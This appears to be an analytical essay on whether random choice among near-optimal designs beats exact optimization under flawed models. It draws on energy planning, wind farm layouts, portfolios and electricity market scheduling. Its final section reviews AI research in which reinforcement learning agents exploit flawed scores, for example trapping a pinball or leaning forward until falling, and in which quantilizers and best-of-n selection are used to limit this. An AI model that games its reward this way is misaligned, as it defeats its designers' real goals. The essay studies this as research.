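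Adding random noise to the prices would still lower the true saving on average. In the example of 1,000 designs, where true savings have a standard deviation of 0.5% and modeling errors have one of 2%, the exact choice truly saved 0.39%. If the planner adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 2% to every modeled saving and then picks the highest, the average true saving drops to 0.28%, because the noise hides some of the model's already limited information. A random pick among the top tenth saves less, 0.21%. Noise in the prices also can't correct a missing constraint or a badly written target, since every run contains the same mistake.

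### Would a random plan be cheaper to build?

Strong evidence shows that artifacts can decide the plan. A price change of 5% or 10% moved German offshore wind between nothing and the maximum, and the wording of a target changed emissions by a quarter. The evidence on whether a planner should therefore choose at random is much weaker, because every cost in these studies comes from the same kind of model that produced the designs.

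Neumann and Brown's 2021 study comes closest to a test, but it measures the slack separately for each set of prices and re-optimizes everything else. It finds that a system with 900 gigawatts of wind can cost within 3% of the cheapest at nearly any prices, but the rest of that system can differ from one set of prices to the next. A planner has to fix the whole design before learning the prices.

All five uncertain prices in that study are yearly costs per kilowatt, so the cost of a fixed design is linear in them, and its average cost over the price ranges equals its cost at the average prices. An exact optimizer run at the midpoints of the ranges therefore returns the design with the lowest expected cost. A design that costs 3% more at the midpoints also costs 3% more on average. If the midpoints are the correct average prices and the goal is to minimize average cost, price uncertainty alone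 is no reason to choose at random, however wide the ranges are.

A random draw could still do better if the midpoints are wrong or the model leaves something out. The 2021 model uses only one year of weather, covers only electricity and ignores reserves. A draw would help with such an omission only if most of the near-equal designs didn't depend on it, and the width of the near-optimal set doesn't show whether they do.

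If designs may cost up to 5% more than the cheapest one, an even random draw over the eight capacities in Hajikazemi and Steinke's model, with the rest of the system chosen to minimize cost, would add at most 4.4% to the cheapest design's cost on average. For a system costing 246 billion euros a year, that is up to 11 billion euros a year. None of these studies measured a benefit from choosing at random that could offset this cost.

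## Optimized designs re-scored with other models and later data

The energy studies couldn't show whether a random plan would be cheaper to build, because the models that produced the plans also supplied the costs. Re-scoring avoids this problem by evaluating a finished design with a model or data not used to choose it. If a design ranked first only because of a model artifact, its lead should disappear when a model without that artifact scores the same designs.

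A single re-scoring has limited power. In the earlier example of 1,000 designs, the best-looking one had a modeled saving of 6.7% and a true saving of 0.39%. A second model with equally large but independent errors would give that design a saving of 0.39% on average, making the overstatement easy to see. But it would rank the design above a randomly chosen one only about 55% of the time, which is too close to 50% to show that the exact choice was better. If both models contained the same mistyped price, re-scoring would not reveal the error.

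Wind farm layouts are well suited to re-scoring. A turbine slows the wind behind it, and this wake reduces the output of any turbine standing in it. The planner looks for turbine positions that maximize the farm's yearly energy, estimating wake losses with fast formulas called engineering wake models. Several competing models exist, so a layout optimized with one can be scored with another.

### Nine turbines, five wake models

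In *Best Practices for Wake Model and Optimization Algorithm Selection in Wind Farm Layout Optimization* (Baker, Stanley and colleagues, 2019), five teams each submitted one layout of nine 3.35-megawatt turbines on the same circular site, using a wake model and search method of their choice. Each team then calculated the yearly energy of all five layouts with its own wake model. The table shows how much less energy each layout produced than the best one, in percent.

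| Layout | Team 1's model | Team 2's model | Team 3's model | Team 4's model | Team 5's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 4's | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Team 5's | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Team 3's | 0.65 | 1.06 | 0.59 | 1.06 | 0.77 |
| Team 1's | 0.62 | 4.05 | 3.87 | 2.33 | 2.09 |
| Team 2's | 5.39 | 5.64 | 1.89 | 7.05 | 4.88 |

Layouts 4 and 5 are nearly identical, and which one ranks first depends on the model. Teams 4 and 5 each found their own layout best. The lead is never more than 0.09%, or about 220 megawatt-hours a year, worth less than 30,000 dollars at the price Baker and colleagues use, so the ranking is arbitrary but has little practical effect.

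The models differ much more in their estimates of how much energy a layout produces. Layout 4 yields 246,942 megawatt-hours a year in team 3's model and 262,350 in team 1's, a difference of 6%, or about 70 times the largest gap between layouts 4 and 5. All five models still rank the same two layouts highest, because most of the difference between models applies to every layout. The models aren't independent, though, since teams 3, 4 and 5 all used versions of one bell-shaped wake formula.

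Layout 1 beats layout 3 by 0.03% in team 1's own model but trails it by 1.3% to 3.3% in the other four models, so its lead is an artifact of team 1's model. A planner with only that model would have preferred layout 1.

But model artifacts don't explain most of the table. If every team had searched its own model thoroughly, each would have found its own layout best. Instead, layouts 4 and 5 scored higher than the teams' own layouts in the models of teams 1, 2 and 3, and team 2's model put layout 4 about 6% above the layout team 2 had submitted. Wind farm layout problems have many local optima, which are arrangements that no small move improves, and these three teams got stuck in poor ones. Baker and colleagues could not tell whether layouts 4 and 5 did well because teams 4 and 5 searched better or because those teams' wake models suited their search methods.

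A coin toss between layouts 4 and 5 would lose at most 0.04% of the energy on average, whichever model is right. Choosing among all five layouts with equal probability would lose between 1.3% and 2.2%, mainly because of one bad layout. That loss arises even though the layouts came from five teams of specialists, about as good a source of trusted proposals as a planner could hope for.

### Eight search methods, one shared model

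In *A comparison of eight optimization methods applied to a wind farm layout optimization problem* (2023), Thomas, Baker and colleagues had people experienced with eight different search methods optimize a layout using the same wake model, to separate the effects of search from those of modeling. The site is based on the Dutch wind farm Borssele III and IV, with 81 turbines of 10 megawatts in five separate areas. The example layout they started with lost 17.28% of its energy to wakes, and the optimized layouts lost between 15.48% and 15.70%.

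A farm that loses 15.48% delivers 84.52% of its potential, so the best of the eight produces only 0.26% more energy than the worst. All eight produce 1.9% to 2.2% more than the starting layout. The layouts are all different, but in each one the turbines are packed tightly along the outer borders and arranged loosely inside, with similar numbers in each of the five areas.

The good layouts seem to lie in a flat region that takes skill to reach. Choosing one of the eight at random would lose at most 0.26% in the shared model, whereas going back to the unoptimized layout would lose about eight times as much. However, every layout was optimized and scored with the same simple model, so the small spread doesn't show whether the eight would stay this close in real wind. If the model overstates the benefit of crowding the borders, all eight are worse than they look, and choosing among them at random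 can't help.

Many of the searches in these studies already use randomness. In the study by Baker and colleagues, team 5 started its search from 1,000 random layouts, and team 4 started from 199 random layouts and one chosen by hand. Both then kept the layout with the most modeled energy. This randomness helps the search escape local optima, but it doesn't protect against errors in the model, because the final selection is still as exact as the solver can make it.

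### Scoring with flow simulations

Simulations that solve equations of air movement through the whole farm are a more independent check than another formula. RANS simulations calculate the average flow. Large-eddy simulations (LES) also follow the larger swirls as they develop, but take far longer to run.

*Gradient-Based Wind Farm Layout Optimization Results Compared with Large-Eddy Simulations* (2022), a preprint by Jared Thomas and three co-authors, optimized the layout of a 38-turbine farm with an engineering model, then scored the starting and optimized layouts with large-eddy simulation (LES). The gain from optimization was larger in LES than in the engineering model, at 9.3% versus 7.7% in turbulent wind and 10.7% versus 10.0% in smoother wind.

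An anonymous referee objected that the simulated box of air, 5 by 5 kilometers and 1 kilometer high, was too small. Air that can't spread out around a wind farm speeds up between the turbines, and the optimized layout could benefit more from this than the starting one. The authors estimated that avoiding the problem would take a box of about 15 by 15 kilometers, far beyond their computing budget. They also estimated that blockage differed between the layouts by about one percentage point on average, which would be too small to explain the whole gain. According to the reference list of *GPU-accelerated wind farm layout search with a distilled endogenous wake model (EndoWake)* (Fischetti and Fischetti, 2026), the journal did not accept the revised paper. The revised paper's result is plausible evidence that optimizing beats not optimizing, but it doesn't compare the best layout with its near-equals.

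The preprint also found that the optimizer had exploited the model, often by lining up turbines along wind directions that the model skipped. An engineering model usually calculates wakes for a limited number of wind directions, so it misses the wake that one turbine casts on another when the wind blows along a skipped direction. In this case, about 50 wind directions were enough that the choice of directions had little influence on the result.

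Fischetti and Fischetti measured this effect with RANS. They optimized layouts for the Swedish offshore farm Lillgrund from five starting layouts, using their own fast model, EndoWake, which calculates the wind speed in each grid cell from the cells upwind of it. The search used five wind directions in each of twelve sectors. When they re-scored the optimized layouts with RANS at the sector centers, which were among the search directions, the average gain in power was 4.06%. Halfway between the centers, the same layouts showed a loss of 1.48%. For a search with PyWake, an established engineering model, over thirty evenly spaced directions, the gain barely changed (1.13% and 1.04%).

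A later test re-scored all the layouts on twelve wind directions, drawn at random for each starting layout after the searches had finished. The PyWake layouts now gained 1.36% on average and the EndoWake layouts 0.58%. With only five starting layouts, PyWake's lead of 0.78 points has a 95% interval from −0.80 to 2.36, so it could easily be chance. Drawing the test conditions at random, rather than the design, gives up no modeled savings, and the optimizer can't line turbines up along the gaps between directions that haven't been drawn yet.

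Another experiment in the same paper varied the number of directions EndoWake used during its search. PyWake scored the final layouts at 360 directions. In the last column, the search accepted a change to the layout only if PyWake also confirmed it at 360 directions.

| Directions in EndoWake | Gain, EndoWake alone | Gain, with PyWake confirming each change |
|---|---|---|
| 360 | 4.05% | 4.29% |
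| 120 | 3.70% | 4.21% |
| 36 | 2.91% | 3.98% |
| 12 | 0.41% | 1.38% |

A search that used only PyWake gained 4.26%. Confirmation recovered most of the loss down to 36 directions, but not at 12, where the search found so few useful changes with the crude model that it stopped early. Scoring with a better model during the search was the remedy for a known artifact, and exact selection with that model did very well.

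An optimizer doesn't always exploit a model's errors by placing turbines where the model overestimates the wind. On a finer grid, EndoWake agreed better with RANS on average but overestimated the wind in a narrow band just beside each wake. About 26% of the turbines stood in this band before optimization, and optimizing lowered that share by about half a percentage point. Fischetti and Fischetti conclude that the search doesn't steer turbines into the band.

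Even RANS can't determine which of the closest layouts is better. Refining the simulation grid changed the farm's power by 2% in one wind direction but changed the gap between two optimized layouts by only 0.10 points, because most of the error is common to both. That change is still larger than every gap between layouts 4 and 5 in the nine-turbine study.

### Learned wake models

Developers now also train neural networks to imitate flow simulations in a small fraction of the computing time. An optimizer may favor designs for which such a network's predictions are wrong. Re-scoring the chosen designs with the original simulation would show whether this happens, but it takes a lot of computing time. In *Validation of RANS-calibrated engineering models and ANN-based surrogate for wind farm flow*, Schøler, Simutis and colleagues (2026) needed 28 to 33 hours on 1,000 processor cores to calculate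 the yearly energy of a single layout with RANS flow simulations.

Schøler and colleagues trained a neural network on RANS results and compared it with two engineering models that they had also calibrated on RANS. The network predicted the flow best in every scenario. But when they re-scored the optimized layouts with RANS, the layouts from an engineering model called TurbOPark produced the most energy, despite that model's larger prediction errors. They suggest that the result depends partly on how hard a model is to optimize. A network's modeled energy may have more local optima, so that the search stops earlier, or its errors may be larger at the layouts the optimizer tends to select. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that prediction accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the resulting design.

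Most studies with learned wake models lack this test. Schøler and colleagues note that several earlier ones optimized layouts without checking them against flow simulations or measurements. *Accelerated wind farm yaw and layout optimisation with multi-fidelity deep transfer learning wake models* (Anagnostopoulos, Bauer and colleagues, 2023) re-scored the layouts from its network, WakeNet, but used FLORIS, the engineering software that WakeNet imitates. This detects WakeNet's errors in imitating FLORIS, but not errors in FLORIS itself.

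Gholami Anjiraki, Santoni and colleagues (2025), in *Wind farm layout optimization using a novel machine learning approach*, came closer to re-scoring an optimized design with another model. They trained a network on LES results, used it to rearrange the twelve turbines of the South Fork farm off Rhode Island, and reported a 2.05% gain in yearly energy. They ran LES on the new layout for three combinations of wind speed and direction, and the network's wind speeds differed from the LES speeds by 2.2% to 2.4% on average. But they used only the network to calculate the energy gain between the old layout and the new one. Turbine power rises with roughly the cube of the wind speed until the turbine reaches full output, so a 2% error in speed can mean a 6% error in power, three times the gain. Much of this error may cancel between the two layouts, but checking this would take LES runs of the old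 layout in the same conditions, which the paper doesn't report.

They also tested the network on only one layout, which was not fully independent of training. It was not among the 14 training cases, but they checked the network against it throughout training and kept the version that did best on it.

### Portfolio weights and later returns

A simulation only approximates a real wind farm, but in investing, researchers can use decades of later returns to calculate what each rule would have earned. The standard method, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, is an exact optimizer that chooses the share of money in each asset to maximize expected return minus a penalty for risk.

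In *On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means*, Best and Grauer (1991) found that when negative holdings were ruled out, a surprisingly small increase in one asset's expected return drove half of the assets out of the portfolio. The portfolio's expected return and risk hardly changed. The energy models likewise have very different designs with nearly equal costs.

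Two assets are enough to show why. Suppose both have a volatility σ, the correlation between them is ρ, and A's expected return is higher by d. With a risk penalty of γ/2 times the variance, the best share of A is

w = 1/2 + d / (2γσ²(1 − ρ))

With σ = 20%, ρ = 0.95 and γ = 3, the investor splits the money evenly if d is zero. If d is only 0.6 percentage points a year, the investor puts the whole portfolio into A, for a risk-adjusted gain of 0.15 points a year.

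The investor has to estimate d from past returns. With T years of data, the standard error of the estimate is σ√(2(1 − ρ)/T). For ten years that is 2 points, more than three times d. If the investor knows the risks exactly and can hold negative amounts, acting on the estimate instead of the true d costs an average of 1/(2γT) a year, or 1.67 points with ten years of data. The optimized portfolio therefore does 1.52 points worse than an even split, and it would need about 111 years of data to break even.

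*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) makes this comparison on seven datasets of actual monthly returns, including American industry sectors, international stock indexes and groups of companies sorted by size and value. It tests fourteen rules for setting portfolio weights, among them the standard method and versions that shrink the estimates or forbid negative holdings. It calculates each rule's weights from a moving window of past data and scores them on the following month's return. The benchmark puts an equal share into every asset.

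None of the fourteen methods was consistently better than equal shares on return per unit of risk, risk-adjusted return or amount of trading. On the dataset of ten S&P 500 sectors plus the market, the standard method had a monthly Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its standard deviation) of 0.38 when scored on the same data used to choose its weights. On later data its ratio was 0.08, against 0.19 for equal shares. With realistic parameters for American stocks, the standard method would need an estimated 3,000 or so months of data to beat equal shares for 25 assets, and about 6,000 for 50.

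Later papers attributed the good results of equal shares to the inputs and the test design. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, argued that equal shares had looked good because the tests estimated expected returns from short moving windows. With longer histories, or even simple but plausible assumptions, optimized portfolios usually beat equal shares on later data. Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, pointed out that the 2009 tests focused on portfolios with high estimation error and extreme trading. Their own rules, which trade much less, beat equal shares even with high transaction costs. Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz Meets Talmud*, mixed optimized weights with equal shares in proportions that depend on the estimation error, and the mixtures beat equal shares in most of their scenarios.

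These replies are consistent with shrinkage theory. Equal shares outperform an optimizer that treats noisy estimates as exact, but usually do worse than one that accounts for the noise. The evidence mostly supports giving the optimizer a good default and having it depart from that default only for strong reasons.

### From monthly trades to a single build

Equal shares average all the options rather than picking one at random, so this evidence has limited bearing on choosing designs at random. Investing everything in one randomly chosen asset has the same expected return as equal shares but more risk. With eleven assets, each with a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.5 with every other, the equal-share portfolio has a volatility of 14.8%, compared with 20% for a single asset.

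The shares of wind and solar capacity in a national plan can be averaged in this way, but wind farm layouts can't, because averaging the turbine positions of two good layouts can put turbines too close together or in each other's wakes. For such designs, a random draw is the only form of softened selection that resembles equal shares, but it loses the lower risk that made equal shares attractive.

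The portfolio tests also gave each rule hundreds of monthly decisions, so luck could average out, and an investor can reverse a bad choice the next month. A planner builds a power line once and uses it for forty years. Repetition would help a planner who makes many random draws, such as when choosing suppliers for hundreds of small solar parks, but not one who draws a single national plan.

A small investor's trades barely affect prices, so researchers can calculate what every trading rule would have earned, even those nobody followed. For infrastructure, they can observe the true cost only of the design that someone builds, so wind researchers have to use RANS and LES simulations as stand-ins for real results from the others.

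Investors' and planners' estimates are wrong in different ways. Expected returns are hard to estimate because a decade of returns is mostly noise. A planner's errors are often systematic, such as a missing constraint or a wrong price, and more years of data don't necessarily reduce them. But planners know many things for certain that investors don't, such as that solar panels produce nothing at night. Equal shares of ten industry sectors are a reasonable investment because each sector is already a sensible mix of companies, but equal shares of every technology in a catalog would make a terrible power system. Equal shares work as a default for infrastructure only if engineers have already removed the bad options.

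## Electricity markets that already choose among near-equal schedules

Unlike a planner who builds once, the operator of an electricity market picks a schedule for its power plants every day, from many that cost almost the same. The choice is arbitrary because the exact problem takes too long to solve, not because anyone designed the market that way. Researchers can calculate who gains and loses from each choice because every schedule comes with prices and payments.

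### Stopping the search early

The unit commitment problem is to decide which power plants to switch on tomorrow and how much each should produce in every hour. In much of the United States, independent system operators solve it for whole regions. Each plant's owner submits an offer that states the cost of starting the plant, keeping it on for an hour and producing each megawatt-hour. The offer also lists physical limits, such as the plant's minimum output and how many hours it must stay on once started. The operator then looks for the schedule that meets the forecast demand at the lowest total offered cost.

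A plant is either on or off, so this is a mixed-integer program. For one summer day in PJM, the market that covers much of the eastern United States, the model that Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs (2018), in *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment*, solved has 1,011 plants and 72,792 on/off variables. The solver first allows plants to be partly on. No real schedule can cost less than the solution to this easier problem, so its cost is a lower bound, z_LB. The solver then forces particular plants on or off and solves again, which raises the lower bound and produces complete schedules along the way. If the best schedule so far costs z and the unknown lowest cost is z\*, then

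z − z\* ≤ z − z_LB

The optimality gap is the right-hand side as a percentage of cost. In the PJM model, the first complete schedule had a gap of 0.023% and actually cost 0.018% more than the cheapest one.

Operators have only a few hours between receiving the offers and publishing the schedule, so they stop the solver when the gap is small enough or time runs out. *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (2024), a paper from two American national laboratories and the University of Tennessee, gives 0.1% and 0.001% as gaps that operators often use, and describes the choice among the schedules within them as random. "Arbitrary" is more accurate, because a solver with the same data and settings will usually return the same schedule, though other settings could have produced a different, equally acceptable one.

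Some schedules tie exactly because two plants with identical offers can swap schedules without changing the total cost. *Exploiting Identical Generators in Unit Commitment* shows when a model can merge such plants into a single unit, which saves the solver from searching through equivalent schedules. The merged model determines how many of the plants should run, but the operator still has to pick which ones.

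When a single utility owned all the plants, a slightly suboptimal schedule only raised costs slightly. In a market, the plants have different owners, and the schedule determines what each of them earns.

### One day in New England

Johnson, Oren and Svoboda (1997) found in *Equity and Efficiency of Unit Commitment in Competitive Electricity Markets* that schedules with negligible differences in total cost gave individual plants significantly different profits. They used 17 stylized plants and demand data from Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility. They computed the schedules with Lagrangian relaxation, the standard method at the time, which replaces the requirement that supply match demand with an hourly price and lets each plant run when that price makes it profitable. The method adjusts the prices repeatedly to bring supply closer to demand, then repairs any remaining imbalance.

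In *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008) repeated the test with 276 New England plants and the offers their owners submitted for a real day. By changing how quickly the price adjustments shrank, they obtained eleven schedules that cost 0.5% to 1.8% more than the minimum of $8.07 million. In each schedule, 109 to 141 plants earned a different amount than under the cheapest one.

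A plant's earnings can change even if its own schedule doesn't. All plants receive the same price for energy in a given hour, normally the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour with the plants that are on. From 6 to 7 p.m., the price in all eleven schedules was more than 45 dollars higher than in the cheapest schedule. One plant produced the same amount in most of the eleven as in the cheapest schedule, but it made an average profit of 479 dollars instead of a loss of 2,387.

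Operators cover such losses with make-whole payments, which top up any plant whose revenue for the day falls short of its offered costs. With these payments included, customers paid an average of 360,000 dollars more under the eleven schedules than under the cheapest one. The eleven schedules cost only 102,000 dollars more to run, and the plants kept the difference.

An extra 102,000 dollars a day would be about 37 million a year, which is a good reason to use a better solver. A mixed-integer solver's first schedule for the same problem cost only 398 dollars more than the cheapest. The solver went through five schedules before reaching the optimum, and each ran only one of two plants with identical offers. One plant ran in four of the schedules and the other in one, though make-whole payments left neither owner worse off.

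The two plants' luck made no difference to their owners, but in a fuller model of the New England market, Sioshansi and colleagues found differences in earnings that make-whole payments didn't remove. The model maximizes the value of electricity to buyers minus its cost, and that maximum was 10.87 million dollars. A schedule 14,000 dollars short of the maximum changed the plants' earnings by an average of 4 cents per megawatt-hour, while one only 73 dollars short changed them by 24 cents. A smaller optimality gap therefore doesn't reliably reduce the effect on owners' earnings.

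### Whether luck evens out over a year

The choice among near-equal schedules can change how much a power plant earns, and the gains and losses may not even out over a year. *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?* (Sioshansi and Tignor, 2012) simulates New England's power system for a whole year under four stopping rules: optimality gaps of 1%, 0.01%, 0.0001% and zero. The total cost was always within 1% of the lowest possible. Of the 276 plants, 105 had the same schedule under all four rules or never ran, but the others could see large differences in earnings. The most affected plant earned $7.3 million with the 1% gap, $13.9 million with the 0.01% gap and $8.1 million under the exact optimum.

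A single hour can account for much of the yearly difference in a plant's earnings between the 0.01% gap and the exact optimum. On 16 September, one plant produced almost the same amount of electricity in both cases, but in one afternoon hour the price was 60 dollars per megawatt-hour under the 0.01% gap and 502 under the exact optimum. The plant earned 234,000 dollars less that day under the 0.01% gap, which was more than half of its shortfall for the year.

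The yearly differences in plant earnings are about the size that independent daily luck would produce. With the 0.01% gap, all the plants together earned about $12 million more than under the exact optimum, and with the 1% gap they earned about $8 million less. If the daily differences that Sioshansi and Tignor report were independent, they would typically add up to $6 to $8 million a year in either direction. The sum of independent differences grows with the square root of the number of days, so it never cancels completely, but it shrinks relative to total earnings over the year. This helps a plant that runs every day much more than one that earns most of its money in a few hours.

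Plants that can start and change output quickly, which often run only when demand peaks, had the most variable earnings. Sioshansi and Tignor worry that this risk will discourage investment in flexible plants, which a system with more wind and solar power needs. That would be a cost to the system that the optimality gap doesn't include and their simulation didn't measure. The simulation also used the offers from a single February day for the entire year, so it shows how much earnings can vary in such a market but not what particular owners in New England gained or lost.

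Their results also depend on customers ignoring prices. When demand fell by 1% for every 10% rise in price, the largest difference in the hourly energy price between an approximate and an exact schedule dropped from $130 to $26.

### What a random pick would cost, and to whom

The PJM model gives the clearest comparison between system cost and payments. Eldridge and colleagues first solved it exactly, then collected 100 schedules within 0.1% of the lowest cost, the tolerance used by MISO, the grid operator in much of the Midwest. The cheapest schedule costs 29.49 million dollars. Picking one of the 100 at random would add about 3,000 dollars on average, or 0.01%, and half of them would add less than 600 dollars.

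Customers' energy payments, however, ranged from 48.2 million to 55.9 million dollars, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 million, more than 400 times the average extra cost. Customers wouldn't lose on average, because the mean payment over the 100 schedules was 53.0 million, slightly below the 53.2 million in the cheapest schedule. But each day's random choice could shift a large sum between customers and the plants' owners.

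This strongly supports the claim that an arbitrary choice can add little to the cost, at least for a planner who counts only the cost of producing electricity. For an owner whose plant depends on a few high-priced hours to stay in business, the same choice can decide whether a year is profitable. The 100 schedules are also not an even sample of all schedules within 0.1% of the optimal cost. The solver found them by continuing to search from the optimum, and many differ only in minor ways, so other near-optimal schedules could cost more or shift more money.

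### Prices that don't depend on the schedule

The standard pricing rule keeps every plant on or off as in the chosen schedule and sets the price at the cost of one more megawatt-hour, so different schedules can have very different prices. In *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs study an alternative that solves a separate problem for the prices, in which every plant that submitted an offer can be partly on. The chosen schedule doesn't enter this problem, so all schedules have the same prices. With these prices, energy payments in the PJM model were $53.7 million for all 100 schedules.

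They give a small example in which a region needs 225 megawatt-hours and a tiny bit more. There are five plants of each of three types:

- Cheap plants produce up to 25 megawatt-hours each at 10 dollars.
- Medium plants produce exactly 25 or nothing, at 15 dollars.
- Expensive plants produce up to 25 at 25 dollars.

The cheapest schedule runs all the cheap plants and four of the medium ones, and an expensive plant supplies the tiny remainder. Any of the five medium plants can be the idle one, so five schedules tie exactly. Under the standard rule, the expensive plant sets the price at 25 dollars, so each medium plant that runs makes a profit of 250 dollars and the idle one makes nothing. Under the alternative rule, running a small fraction of the fifth medium plant would cover the remainder, so the price is 15 dollars and every medium plant makes no profit, whether or not it runs.

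The alternative rule also takes 250 dollars from each cheap plant and lowers the customers' bill from 5,625 to 3,375 dollars. Changing the pricing rule can move far more money than the arbitrary choice it neutralizes. It didn't in the PJM model, because payments under the alternative rule were within 1% of those for the cheapest schedule under the standard rule.

Eldridge and colleagues prove a limit on the redistribution, which they define as the sum of all changes in the plants' profits and in the customers' position, ignoring signs. The proof compares a schedule that costs z with the cheapest, which costs z\*:

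1. The prices are the same for both schedules, so the most that a plant could earn by choosing its own output is also the same.
2. A plant's actual profit falls short of that maximum by at most its lost opportunity, the extra profit it could have made at those prices. Its profits under the two schedules therefore differ by at most the sum of its two lost opportunities.
3. Let L be the total cost if every plant chose its most profitable output and the operator bought any missing electricity, or sold any surplus, at the same prices. The lost opportunities under a schedule that costs z add up to at most z − L.
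4. The changes in the plants' profits therefore add up to at most (z − L) + (z\* − L), and the same limit holds for the customers.

Adding the two limits gives

redistribution ≤ 2(z − z\*) + 4(z\* − L)

The first term is small if the solver stops close to the optimum. The second is small if the problem with partly-on plants closely approximates the real one, which depends on how tightly the modeler writes the constraints. The table shows the average redistribution as a percentage of system cost, over 164 schedules for a standard 96-plant test system and 71 schedules for PJM.

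| Plants that can be partly on when the operator calculates prices | Test system | PJM |
|---|---|---|
| None (the standard rule) | 10.1% | 0.80% |
| Only plants in the chosen schedule | 25.1% | 0.48% |
| All plants, with loose constraints | 2.28% | 0.02% |
| All plants, with tight constraints | 0.12% | 0.01% |

The limit doesn't apply to the first two rules, because their prices depend on the schedule. According to Eldridge and colleagues, the rule MISO had adopted by about 2018 resembled the second, which did worse than the standard rule on the test system.

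The tight rule supports random choice only by making it harmless. If nobody's earnings depend on the schedule, an owner has no reason to object to a random pick, but there is also no unfairness for it to correct. The exact choice still saves about 3,000 dollars a day. The rule better supports stopping the solver early.

It also has a drawback. At its prices, 43% of the plants in the PJM model could have earned more by running differently, compared with 13% under the standard rule. The average missed gain was smaller, though, at 155 dollars compared with 697.

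Sioshansi and Tignor discuss a more radical remedy, in which owners decide for themselves when to run their generators, so no operator has to choose arbitrarily between schedules. But they also cite their earlier estimates that poor coordination between owners could raise costs by 4% and payments by 85%.

### A lottery instead of an accident

Under the standard pricing rule, an operator could choose among near-equal schedules at random instead of using whichever one the solver happens to return. It would announce the procedure and how far above the minimum cost a schedule may be, compute many schedules within that limit and pick one with a public random number.

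For exact ties, a lottery is clearly fairer. Suppose the five medium plants face the same day 365 times, and the solver always leaves out the plant listed last in the data file. Four owners each make 91,250 dollars a year and the fifth makes nothing. With a daily lottery, each makes 73,000 dollars on average, usually within about 4,000 either way. Fairness is harder to define when the schedules are only nearly equal. Drawing every schedule with equal probability favors plants that appear in many of them, and a plant can appear in many simply because the other plants can be arranged in many interchangeable ways.

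An announced lottery is also easier to defend. Eldridge and colleagues suggest that an owner who found a cheaper schedule that was more profitable for its plant could call the operator's choice "arbitrary and capricious". When they wrote in 2018, nobody had argued this in legal proceedings, and they couldn't tell whether that was because such claims were weak or because owners didn't know what they had missed. With a lottery, an owner could check the published draw against a rule that regulators had approved. But the operator would have to compute many schedules in the few hours it has, and explain to owners who lost the draw that it had passed over a cheaper schedule on purpose.

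A lottery does little to discourage manipulation, because the incentive comes from the difference between winning and losing. In the working paper's version of the 15-plant example, the medium plants that leave the decision to the operator are equally likely to be the idle one, as in a fair lottery, and each has an expected profit of 200 dollars. If the others leave the decision to the operator, a medium plant can guarantee itself 250 dollars by committing to run regardless of price. In the equilibrium where all five follow the same strategy, each commits 83% of the time. On about 40% of days all five commit, the price falls to 10 dollars, and the medium plants lose money. Their average profit drops to about 71 dollars, although customers pay less. The average system cost rises by about 1.8% (the paper gives 1.44%, which doesn't match its own probabilities).

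A fixed tie-breaking rule doesn't solve this either, because the plant that always loses the tie has the strongest reason to commit itself. At a price of 15 dollars, no plant has a reason to commit itself.

Owners could also exploit the slack. A slack of 0.1% in the PJM model is about 29,500 dollars, which is small for the whole system but large for one plant. Suppose a plant is due to produce 1,000 megawatt-hours and an equally cheap schedule exists without it. Under exact optimization, the plant drops out if its owner raises the offer by a cent. With the lottery, the owner could raise it by 29 dollars per megawatt-hour and the plant would stay in the draw, and if it won, the make-whole payment would cover the inflated offer. Owners could try the same thing with an operator that stops its solver at 0.1%, but they can't count on the solver stopping at an expensive schedule. Limiting the lottery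 to schedules within 600 dollars of the cheapest would still leave half of the 100 schedules in the draw, and the owner could then add only about 60 cents per megawatt-hour.

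## Tests of softened selection in AI systems

The electricity market studies calculated what a random pick would cost, but they assumed the plants' offers were correct, so they couldn't show whether random choice protects against a wrong cost model. AI researchers have tested this directly by giving a system a flawed score, letting it choose by that score, and then measuring how good the choice really is.

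### Quantilizers that learned from human players

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tests softened selection in three simulated environments. The score in each environment rewards something close to the real goal, and Carey had recordings of people playing in each one.

| Environment | What the flawed score rewards | What the designer wants | Recordings |
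|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Being far to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | Leaning forward | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to raise its score, exploited the flaw every time. In Mountain Car it stayed on the right-hand hill without reaching the finish, in Hopper it leaned forward and fell over, and in Video Pinball it trapped the ball where it could bounce forever.

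Carey built a quantilizer by ranking the recordings by the flawed score, keeping the best fraction q and training a neural network to imitate only those. The results chart lists q values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, but the method description gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5. As a second comparison, Carey used a network that imitated all the recordings, which is equivalent to q = 1.

The quantilizers had higher true scores than the reinforcement learning agent in all three environments, but only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 in Hopper, clearly beat plain imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, so the abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is too strong.

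Hopper probably suited the method because people who leaned further forward also tended to play better, so the flawed score picked out good players. A small q also leaves few recordings to imitate. The best 1% is 38 recordings in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. Video Pinball is the one environment where the quantilizer's guarantee applies, because the hidden part of the goal can only lower the score there, but the quantilizer still did no better than imitation. Most of the protection in these experiments came from staying close to what people do, with or without selection.

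### Best-of-n and the fall in true quality

A simpler test uses language models. In best-of-n selection, the model generates n answers to the same question, a reward model scores each by how much people are likely to prefer it, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer.

Best-of-n sampling approximates a quantilizer with q = 1/n, so it is already a mild form of softened selection. Like that quantilizer, it selects any given answer with at most n times the probability of drawing it once, because the answer must appear among the n samples to be selected.

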